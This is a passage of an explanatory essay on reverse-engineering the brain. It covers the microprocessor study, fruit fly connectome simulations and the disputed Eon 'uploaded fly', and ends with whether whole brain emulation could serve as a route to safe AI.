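
| Analysis | Apparent finding | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| How often a transistor spikes at each brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors strongly prefer a particular brightness | The transistors shown as examples have no direct role in setting the brightness |
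| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs look almost independent, but the whole group is coordinated, as in brains | Very simple connections can produce the same pattern |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms at many frequencies, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, the register that holds the results of sums does not affect the other registers | It does affect them |
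| Reducing all activity to six basic patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock, and one follows its switching between reading and writing memory | These signals are real, but they say little about how the chip processes information |

Some of the results were correct. The Granger analysis, for instance, showed that the circuits that decode instructions influence those that record the processor's status. But a scientist who didn't already know the design could not have told the correct results from the false ones.

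Jonas and Kording accept the obvious objection that a chip is not a brain. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and the brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But they argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study, because it is small, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can do anything they like to it.

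The chip and the brain store information in different places, which weakens the comparison, at least for the experiment with disabled transistors. This processor runs whatever program is in memory, so the differences between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders were mostly outside the chip. Brains store much of what they learn in their own connections, so damage to one area could reveal more about a particular ability. Jonas and Kording themselves mention that destroying single neurons can markedly change the behaviour of a worm or a fly. But brains can adapt to damage in ways that the chip cannot, which makes such experiments harder to interpret.

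The study shows that, even with complete and noiseless data, these methods can produce results that look like real findings about a brain without revealing how the system works. This is a serious problem for any project that expects enough data to bring understanding, although the study does not prove that the methods fail on brains.

The same study also contains a success for bottom-up research. The map of the chip's wiring was good enough to build a simulation that runs the original games, because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. The worm's connectome lacks this information about neurons. Detailed knowledge of the parts made it possible to build a working copy of the chip, but it did not explain how the chip works.

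### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, thought that Jonas and Kording had repeated a common mistake in neuroscience by paying too little attention to what the system was doing. Jonas and Kording studied the chip during ten seconds of a game that nobody was playing, which hardly counts as behaviour. An engineer copying the machine would first study how the figures move, how players score points and how the screen responds to the joystick, and then look for the parts of the chip that make these things happen. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that disabling transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

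Krakauer and colleagues argue, like Marr, that scientists should usually analyse a behaviour before they look for the neurons behind it. Their best example is the barn owl, which can find the source of a sound in complete darkness. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could use this delay. In his model, signals from the two ears enter a row of cells from opposite ends, and a cell responds only if both signals reach it at the same time.

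In the simplest version, the row has length *L* and the signals travel along it at speed *v*. If the sound reaches the left ear at time t_L and the right ear at time t_R, the signals meet at this distance from the left end:

x = L/2 + v(t_R − t_L)/2

For a sound straight ahead, the two times are equal and the signals meet in the middle. For a sound from the left, the left signal starts first and passes the middle before they meet. The position of the responding cell therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

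Jeffress had worked out this mechanism from the task. Decades later, experimenters looking for the delays and the coincidence-detecting cells found them in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised the mechanism from recordings and anatomy alone.

Gerbils complicate the example because they also locate sounds from the delay between their ears, but use a different algorithm and a different circuit. Studying the task gave researchers a good hypothesis, but only experiments on neurons could show which animals it was true of. Krakauer and colleagues accept this and call for a mixture of methods, in which behavioural work comes first and research on neurons then tests and corrects it.

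The strongest objection from the bottom-up side is that scientists may be studying the wrong behavioural categories. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, argues that neuroscience took terms such as attention, memory and emotion from philosophy and everyday speech. People coined these words long before they knew about neurons, so there is little reason to expect each word to match a distinct brain mechanism. He wrote the essay in 2001, when a journal rejected it, and published the original text almost two decades later.

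His main evidence is the theta rhythm, a regular wave of activity in the hippocampus. As a student, Buzsáki worked for Endre Grastyán, who believed the rhythm in cats accompanied the orienting response, an animal's reaction to something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, believed it accompanied voluntary movement. Buzsáki tried to refute Vanderwolf by finding the rhythm in animals that were keeping still. Whenever he thought he had, critics replied that the animal was planning to move. Other researchers linked the rhythm to attention, working memory and many other things. After 50 years and hundreds of experiments, researchers had not agreed on what it was for.

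Buzsáki proposed starting from the brain instead. Researchers would record many neurons at once and predict each neuron's spikes in two ways, from the animal's behaviour and from the activity of the other neurons. If the second prediction was much better, the researchers' description of the behaviour was missing something. In time they could replace the inherited terms with ones that fit the brain better. When he published the essay, he added that new technology alone could not rescue neuroscience and that observations needed a theory to organise them.

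The owl and theta rhythm examples suggest that which side is right depends on whether scientists can state the task exactly. Locating a sound is a precisely defined physical problem, so Jeffress could start from the behaviour and work out what a solution would require. Nobody has a comparable definition of attention or planning, so scientists who work top-down from those terms may search the brain for something that exists only in our vocabulary.

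### Spaun, a model built from functions

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo showed in 2012 that they could build a brain model by starting from the functions it should perform. Their paper *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* introduced Spaun, a simulated brain with about 2.5 million simplified spiking neurons. The team first decided what each region of the model should compute, based on what neuroscientists believed about the corresponding region of the human brain. They then calculated the connection strengths that would make groups of neurons carry out those computations.

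Spaun takes small images of digits and symbols as input and responds by drawing with a simulated arm. It can perform eight tasks without changes to the model between them. These include copying and recognising handwritten digits, repeating lists from memory, counting, answering questions about a list, learning which of several choices brings the most reward, and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests.

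Spaun had about 80 times as many neurons as Blue Brain's 2015 model of rat cortex, and IBM's cat-scale simulation had about 650 times as many as Spaun. Of the three, only Spaun could perform tasks. Its abilities came from its design rather than from its size or the realism of its cells.

Spaun cannot learn an entirely new kind of task, and its eye does not move, so it cannot choose what to look at. Its success is evidence that the functions its designers chose are sufficient for the eight tasks, but a different set might work just as well, and the brain might use neither. Jonas and Kording, who cite Spaun as an early sign of human-like behaviour in such models, make this point about large theories of the brain in general. They see so many possible models that they would be impressed if any current one matched the human brain to a reasonable degree. If the brain is simple enough, someone may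 eventually guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but otherwise the guessing may never end.

### What better measurement could settle

Schierwagen (2012), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, lists four possible reasons why attempts to model the brain have disappointed. The models may have the wrong parameters, they may be too simple, the computers may be too weak, or scientists may be missing something fundamental. He observes that most modellers consider only the first three, all of which lead to requests for more data or larger projects.

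Better measurement could correct wrong parameters and thereby reduce underdetermination. This may be enormously difficult in practice, but the argument doesn't show that it is impossible. Measurement can also show whether a model is too simple, for example through Koch and Buice's imitation game.

More data of the same kind could not solve the problem the microprocessor study raises, because Jonas and Kording already had all of it. They suggest experiments that isolate one computation at a time, along with better theories and methods of analysis. They also recommend testing those methods on machines whose workings are known before trusting them on brains. Scientists also cannot work out what task an animal is performing from recordings of its neurons alone. Buzsáki's method might reveal that a behavioural category is poor, but a scientist would still have to think of a better one.

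Schierwagen believes that something fundamental is missing. Reverse engineering assumes that a system's parts interact weakly enough for scientists to study them separately and then combine the results. He argues that scientists should give up this assumption for the brain, because its parts evolved together and affect one another too strongly. If he is right, even perfect measurements of isolated parts would not explain the whole.

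The conclusion that the brain cannot be broken into parts that can be studied separately goes further than the evidence. Engineers designed the 6502 in separate modules, and the methods of neuroscience still failed to explain it, so the same failure on a brain would not show that the brain lacks such parts. The lobster circuit is evidence against the conclusion, at least for small networks. Prinz and colleagues chose model neurons that behave like the real cells do when cut off from the rest of the circuit, including some that fire steadily when alone. When these neurons were connected, hundreds of thousands of the resulting circuits produced the lobster's rhythm.

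## Simulations built on measured wiring: the fruit fly, 2018–2026

Once scientists had the complete wiring of a more capable animal than the worm, they could test how much simulations improve with better measurements. The adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, walks, flies, courts and learns with a brain of about 140,000 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published that brain's connectome, which includes more than 50 million synaptic connections. The same year, two teams used measured fly wiring to predict what individual neurons do, and most of their predictions were right. These are among the best results so far for bottom-up brain simulation, although both teams studied circuits whose function scientists already knew.

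### Cheaper maps

White's group had traced the worm's neurons by hand, but software did most of the tracing for the fly. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, computer vision software follows each cell from one electron-microscope image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The images for FlyWire came from one female brain and were available by 2018, but correcting the first version of the map took 33 person-years.

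Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. A map of the fly brain would have cost about $2.3 billion at the worm price, compared with about $14 million at the zebrafish price.

The images also helped show whether a given connection excites or inhibits, a problem that had troubled worm modellers. Software can predict a fly neuron's chemical transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and the transmitter indicates the connection's likely effect. Before these maps, modellers had to infer the fly's wiring, much as Blue Brain did for the rat. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, from 2019, describes a network of 20,089 neurons with connections predicted from images of separate cells.

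### A brain model with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model of about 127,400 neurons. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, one of the simplest kinds of spiking model. Each neuron *i* has a voltage vᵢ and a synaptic input gᵢ, which follow these rules:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

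dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ ← gᵢ + wⱼᵢ, whenever neuron *j* spikes

According to the first rule, input raises the voltage while a leak pulls it back towards its resting value V₀, which is −52 millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and sets the speed of both changes. The second rule makes the input fade, with τ at 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 and cannot spike again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike affects other neurons after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, by an amount that depends on the wiring:

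wⱼᵢ = ± W × Nⱼᵢ

Nⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* in the connectome, and the sign comes from the predicted transmitter. W, the strength of a single synapse, is the same throughout the brain. It was the model's only free parameter, and the team set it to 0.275 millivolts. They took the other constants from earlier models and recordings and used the same values for every neuron.

For example, suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its input jumps by 27.5 millivolts and then fades, which raises its voltage by at most 4.3 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to spike, so it stays silent. Two such spikes arriving together would raise the voltage by up to 8.7 millivolts, which is enough to make the neuron spike.

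The team first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. MN9 responded in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths.

They then ran a broader test on 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region. They activated each type in the model and used light to activate it in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. It was right about 101 types, or 95%. But most types had no effect, so always predicting no movement would have been right 87% of the time. The more impressive result is that the model found ten of the 14 types that lift the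 proboscis, with only one false alarm.

Some predictions went against what scientists expected. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both points. In a separate circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the cell, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Someone looking only at the synapse counts would probably expect both groups to activate it, but in the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the other group's effect.

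Altogether, Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. Excluding the test of 106 cell types, 84% were correct. Many of the predictions concerned perturbations, so their success is much stronger evidence for the model than a general resemblance to brain activity would be. The simulated neurons were far simpler than Blue Brain's, which suggests that, at least in these two circuits, measured wiring mattered more than detailed cell models.

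Some of the errors had likely explanations. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting an inhibitory neuron that is already silent changes nothing. This may be why the model wrongly predicted that Phantom neurons would have no effect on feeding. Usnea neurons matter for feeding in real flies but not in the model, and further experiments suggested that they use neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also omits hunger and other internal states, and the team did not expect it to predict exact firing rates correctly. They chose feeding and grooming partly because the inputs and outputs were well known, so the 91% may not apply to the rest of the brain.

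### Adding a task to the wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues found another way to deal with unknown parameters. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Its wiring repeats across the eye, so they merged several partial maps into one pattern of 64 cell types and copied it across 721 columns, producing a model with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

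Many neurons in this part of the brain do not spike, so the model gives each one a smoothly changing voltage. In simplified form, the equation is:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + rᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ Nᵢⱼ max(0, Vⱼ) + Iᵢ

Vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, τᵢ determines how quickly it changes, and rᵢ is its resting level. Nᵢⱼ is the measured number of synapses from neuron *j*, sᵢⱼ is +1 or −1 for excitation or inhibition, and αᵢⱼ is the strength of one synapse. The term max(0, Vⱼ) means neuron *j* sends a signal only while its voltage is above zero. Iᵢ is the light that reaches the neuron if it is a photoreceptor.

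The team set N and s from biological data and found τ, r and α by training. All neurons of one type shared τ and r, and all connections between the same two types shared α, which left 734 parameters to train. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate more than a million.

The team trained the network on clips from an animated film, adjusting the 734 numbers until the network could estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small additional network, the decoder, computed the estimate from the activity of the model neurons. The decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by comparing successive images, and the fly network had to do that itself. The team used no recordings of neural activity in training.

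The team then compared the model's neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases, others when it decreases. The team trained 50 versions of the model, and the typical prediction of the ten best was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference scientists had measured. The best single version was correct for 30 of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges, that T5 cells respond to moving dark ones, and that the cells feeding into them are not selective for direction. For T4, the models reproduced the mechanism, in which fast excitation and delayed inhibition arrive from slightly different parts of the visual field.

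To find out why this worked, the team removed one constraint at a time. With the measured wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the model predicted the preferences for light or dark well but the preferences for direction poorly. When the team kept the training but specified only which cell types connect, the predictions were poor. The wiring rules out mechanisms that need connections the fly doesn't have, and the task rules out parameters that leave the network unable to detect motion.

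The constraints work best when each neuron connects to few others, because fewer mechanisms are then possible. The team showed this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. Using only a network's wiring and its task, they trained a copy, then compared the activity of its neurons with that of the matching neurons in the original. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the network had 10% of all possible connections and 0.38 when it had 80%. Adding noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

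Even so, the 50 versions of the fly model ended up with different parameters, as the lobster circuits had. One subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. Some versions predicted this, others predicted a preference for downward motion, and others predicted none. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, at 5.297, but the downward group's was nearly as low, at 5.316. The downward versions also swapped the light and dark preferences of two cell types that feed into T4. A researcher who measures the T4 cell's preferred direction in a living fly can therefore reject the wrong versions and also learn about the two input cell types.

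This model combines bottom-up and top-down research. It worked partly because scientists already knew that the circuit detects motion, and could define that task as precisely as Jeffress defined the owl's. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that parameters found this way depend on the chosen task and may need refitting for another one. Nobody could yet state a suitable task for most of the brain.

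### Eon's virtual fly and its 91%

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, pauses to clean itself and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model, is Eon's head of engineering.

Two days later, Eon Systems published a more cautious account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had connected Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The combined system works in steps of 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then reads a few of the brain's output neurons and turns their activity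 into commands such as turn, walk or groom. The body's movement changes what the fly senses in the next step.

Controllers separate from the brain model moved the legs, having learned to imitate the movements of real flies. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, but Eon used only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one would affect the body. Activity in the visual system had little influence on what the simulated fly did, and the company called it "somewhat 'decorative'". Eon also warned against treating the results as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

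Critics thought this account contradicted the announcement. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's controllers could turn even random signals into steps. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants developers to compare a model's internal activity with that of a real brain instead of judging the model by whether the simulated fly reaches the food.

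Andregg replied that uploading comes in different levels. According to the essay, however, Shiu's model was already a partial upload by this standard in 2024, before it had a body. One reader defended Eon on the grounds that artificial networks usually keep working when engineers delete connections or add noise, so a rough copy of a brain might work too. Another reader objected that random errors tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a whole signalling system changes all the neurons it affects in related ways. The missing neuropeptides are an error of this second kind.

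Andregg also wrote that the fly "has 91% behavior accuracy", without explaining the figure. A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not work out what it meant, and Eon's technical account does not mention it. It most likely comes from the 2024 paper, in which 91% of the 164 tested predictions were correct. Andregg attributes the accuracy to the connections, the synapse counts, the signs and the simple neuron model, which are also the components of the 2024 model. If that is the source, the 91% measures how well a brain model without a body predicted the results of experiments on feeding and grooming, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

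Eon's launch text, which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives a different figure, 95%, for the 2024 model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. This matches the feeding test, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct, but neither figure is evidence about the virtual fly.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues posted a preprint showing that a simulated fly's walking can reveal little about the brain model behind it. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and called the result a digital sphinx. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that the fly's body sends sensory information to the worm network, which responds according to the worm's wiring. An artificial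 neural network then converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into signals for the fly's leg muscles.

The team trained the system with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The fly's body learned to walk realistically, even though worms have no legs and their wiring did not evolve to control any.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose the worm's motor neurons show one pattern of activity when a fly's leg is on the ground and another when it is in the air. The artificial network then only has to learn which pattern should lift the leg and which should lower it. Almost any two patterns will work if they differ. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons provide enough variety for deep learning to produce realistic behaviour.

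The sphinx therefore simulates walking, in the strict sense, without emulating a fly, because its output looks right but has the wrong cause. This seriously weakens realistic movement as evidence that a brain model is correct, since training can make up for a model that has nothing to do with the animal.

The problem affects the fly models to different degrees, as the table shows.

| Model | Measured wiring | What people chose or trained | Main test |
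|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | fly brain | one constant | 164 predictions about feeding and grooming |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | fly motion pathway | 734 parameters, trained to detect motion | recordings of neurons from 26 studies |
| Eon Systems | both of the above | links between brain and body, and controllers for the body | a video of the fly's behaviour |
| Digital sphinx | worm nervous system | a network that turns worm activity into leg movements | whether the fly's body could walk |

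This objection mostly doesn't apply to Shiu's 2024 model, since nobody trained it to behave like a fly and it failed when the team shuffled its wiring. Lappalainen's team did train their model, but its decoder could not detect motion, and they judged the model by its individual neurons rather than by its performance on the task. The objection applies much more strongly to Eon's fly. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on Lappalainen's visual model, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly. The magazine reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, whereas the company describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's point holds either way, because something other than the connectome supplies the leg movements.

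Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told the magazine that the virtual fly was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Cowley suggests repeating the training with randomly connected neurons as a control. Unless the real wiring does better than the random network, the walking is not evidence in favour of the fly's connectome. Any improvement shows how much the real wiring contributes. A modeller could also silence a neuron in the model and in living flies and check whether the same behaviour changes, as Shiu's team did for feeding.

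### The whole nervous system of a male fly

The FlyWire map stopped at the neck, so Eon's engineers had no measured route from the brain to the motor neurons of the legs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that about 1,300 neurons carry signals down from the brain to the nerve cord, and about 1,800 carry signals up. Before this study mapped the brain and cord together, scientists had mapped them in different animals and had matched only a minority of these neurons.

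In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it for Google in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Three companion papers used the map to study vision, taste and social behaviour.

Within days, people on social media posted demonstrations in which the fly's connectome appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber, control a robot and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for their source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run from the senses to the muscles through the fly's own wiring. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said it had been overtrained on one song and did not work on others. It also made little use of what the fly saw.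 Other programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself through training. These demonstrations have the same weakness as Eon's fly, since the training could account for the behaviour.

Researchers have been trying to find out how much of the fly's behavior its wiring can produce. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) includes the connectome in a trained network that controls a simulated body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) leaves out the training, and *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) addresses the question directly. According to *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes still work when engineered actuators move the body, but coordination requires stand-ins. Mineault considers a complete loop from sensation to movement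 through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### Zebrafish, mice and people

The larval zebrafish may be the next animal to get a model of this kind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can record activity from nearly all of its brain, and that several teams have imaged whole brains in enough detail to see synapses, though people are still correcting the maps. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a preliminary dataset of both activity and wiring from the same fish. Modellers could use such data to check whether an individual's wiring predicts its own activity, which they could not do with the FlyWire brain.

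The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fly brains in three to eight years. This may be too optimistic, since similar forecasts for the worm were badly wrong. A fly emulation would have to include the neuropeptides, internal states and learning that the 2024 models leave out.

A mouse brain is much harder to emulate because it has about 70 million neurons. Researchers have recorded from roughly a million neurons in the cortex at once, and the Allen Institute describes a model of about 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. At $100 per neuron, mapping the whole brain would cost $7 billion. The cost could be higher, because mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes that take people longer to check. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon nevertheless planned in March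 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

Researchers might learn less from even a complete mouse connectome than from the fly's. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what flies do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does is learned. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and emulating one is probably decades away. Computers can already run simplified networks of nearly that size, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that the computers don't have enough memory, or fast enough links between processors, to run them well.

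Kording and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of brain imaging is growing much faster than the amount of data from electrical recordings, which doubles only about every seven years. They propose using small samples to learn how structure determines function. Researchers would stimulate pieces of living tissue, record how the synapses and cells respond, and then image the same tissue with its molecules labelled. A machine-learning system trained on these paired recordings and images would predict the missing parameters of tissue that had only been imaged. The group suggests starting with the retina, where the input is light, the output is spikes and the cell types are well known. They accept that the programme fails if the method does not work there.

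## Brain emulation as a plan for safe AI, 2008–2026

Reliable methods for turning brain scans into working models would interest AI safety researchers as well as neuroscientists. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI built from scratch will have good values, but a faithful emulation of a decent person's brain might already have them. A plan based on this idea depends on three claims: an emulation would keep the values of the person it copies, emulations could arrive before other powerful AI, and research on them would not speed up more dangerous kinds of AI. In 2026, the claim about timing looks weakest.

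### Emulated people, emulated researchers and partial copies

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom gave scientific, economic and philosophical reasons for studying emulation, but did not present it as a safety measure. The workshop behind their report set aside ethics and social effects. They mentioned the risk that other technologies, such as AI, would overtake emulation. They also thought emulation had a clearer goal than AI, because nobody could measure how far AI was from success.

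In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expected the arrival of emulations to lead eventually to a second transition, to more powerful AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his argument, he thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer but was unsure whether it would make the two together safer.

Some supporters have been more confident. The text for a 2023 workshop at the Foresight Institute describes software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains" (reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *What can AI do for Whole Brain Emulation*, 2025). Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* makes the more modest claim that emulation could help with alignment by improving our understanding of human nature.

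In the most ambitious version of the plan, emulated people would be the first very capable digital minds and increase their own abilities in careful steps. In another version, many copies of trusted researchers would run at high speed to solve alignment before anyone builds dangerous AI. More modest proposals would use only some of the brain's workings. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes coarse simulations of the brain alongside full emulations. Mineault and colleagues' 2024 roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, considers training AI systems on brain data. Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values without giving it any power.

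These versions need very different degrees of fidelity. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn, while an "individual" emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Copying a trusted researcher requires an individual emulation. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first emulations to be generic, because scientists will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation might have human-like drives, but it would not be a copy of any one person whose character could be checked.

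### Would an emulation keep a person's values?

A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain and contain almost nothing of a particular person. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI cannot show individual neurons. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. According to Schons, who led the work on the 2025 emulation report, the model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed.

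An emulation with the right wiring could still go wrong. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a LessWrong essay written with help from an AI model, separates how neurons respond to signals from how the brain changes with experience. Neuroscientists have tested equations for the responses, which take milliseconds to seconds, for decades. The changes take minutes to weeks and involve genes, hormones and sleep as well as synapses. Existing models of these changes reproduce laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold for natural brain activity. This is hard to test because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys the tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapse again the next day.

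An emulation that reproduced only the brain's fast responses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. One with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first and then gradually become a different person. The essay compares such errors to the effects of drugs and small genetic differences, and suggests that an uploaded person might turn out "effectively drunk or insane". The comparison is only suggestive, but alcohol changes people's judgement within an hour without rewiring their brains, so correct wiring is not enough to preserve character.

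Emulated people would also live under conditions no human has experienced. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a crude virtual environment might feel confining to emulated people and harm their long-term well-being. To keep up with AI, they would have to make themselves much smarter, a far larger change than any drug causes. The LessWrong author doubts that even a perfect copy would remain trustworthy under these conditions, and thinks engineers could more easily understand changes to an AI system they had designed.

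Running emulations very fast would add to the strangeness, but early hardware would probably limit this. The essay assumes that the model updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. To run *N* times faster than a real brain, all the processors must therefore finish each update within:

100/N microseconds

With 20,000 processors, the calculations for each update take about 11 microseconds. At five times normal speed, each update must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for communication between processors. At ten times normal speed, the limit is ten microseconds, which is too short even for the calculations. Better chips could raise the maximum speed, but a team of early emulated researchers could not do a century of work in a year.

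Testing an emulation's values would be difficult too. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers. For people, they describe a test in which outsiders who know the person try to tell the emulation from the original. They consider an individual copied if the emulation's activity resembles that person's brain activity more than it resembles anyone else's. An emulation could meet this standard and still be more impulsive or less honest than the original. Conversation would quickly reveal large errors, but mistakes in the learning rules might take months to show.

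The digital sphinx, whose fly body learned to walk using a worm's wiring, shows that training can produce the right behaviour from the wrong brain. Likewise, if engineers fill gaps in a scan by training the emulation to talk like a particular person, its conversation is no longer good evidence that they copied the brain correctly. They would also need to compare its internal activity with the original brain's. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Scanning would also destroy the original brain, so any recordings would have to be made beforehand.

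### When could a human emulation arrive?

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated their dates from the falling price of computing. For a model about as detailed as Blue Brain's, they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step and 10,000 steps per second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second

They then projected price trends forward to estimate when a given budget would buy this much computing. Their figures imply that $1 billion would be enough in 2022 on the trend for supercomputers and in 2049 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail is enough, and emulation of small mammals one to two decades earlier.

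The date of 2022 was far too early. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second of the kind a brain model needs, so 10²² operations per second would take about 150 million H100s. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites a forecast that the world will have computing power equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. However, estimates of the computing power a brain model needs have fallen. The essay starts from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and suggests that skipping idle synapses and making other savings could reduce this to 10¹⁸ or less.

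Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience to the calculation. He generated 100,000 scenarios with random dates for each requirement, and counted emulation as possible once the last one arrived:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

If emulation ever becomes possible, the chance in the model that it happens before 2064 is 50%, before 2053 is 25% and before 2040 is 2.4%. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg warned that many of the inputs were his own guesses. His guess about hardware now looks doubtful, since Schons thinks the main obstacle is a lack of data for setting the parameters of brain models.

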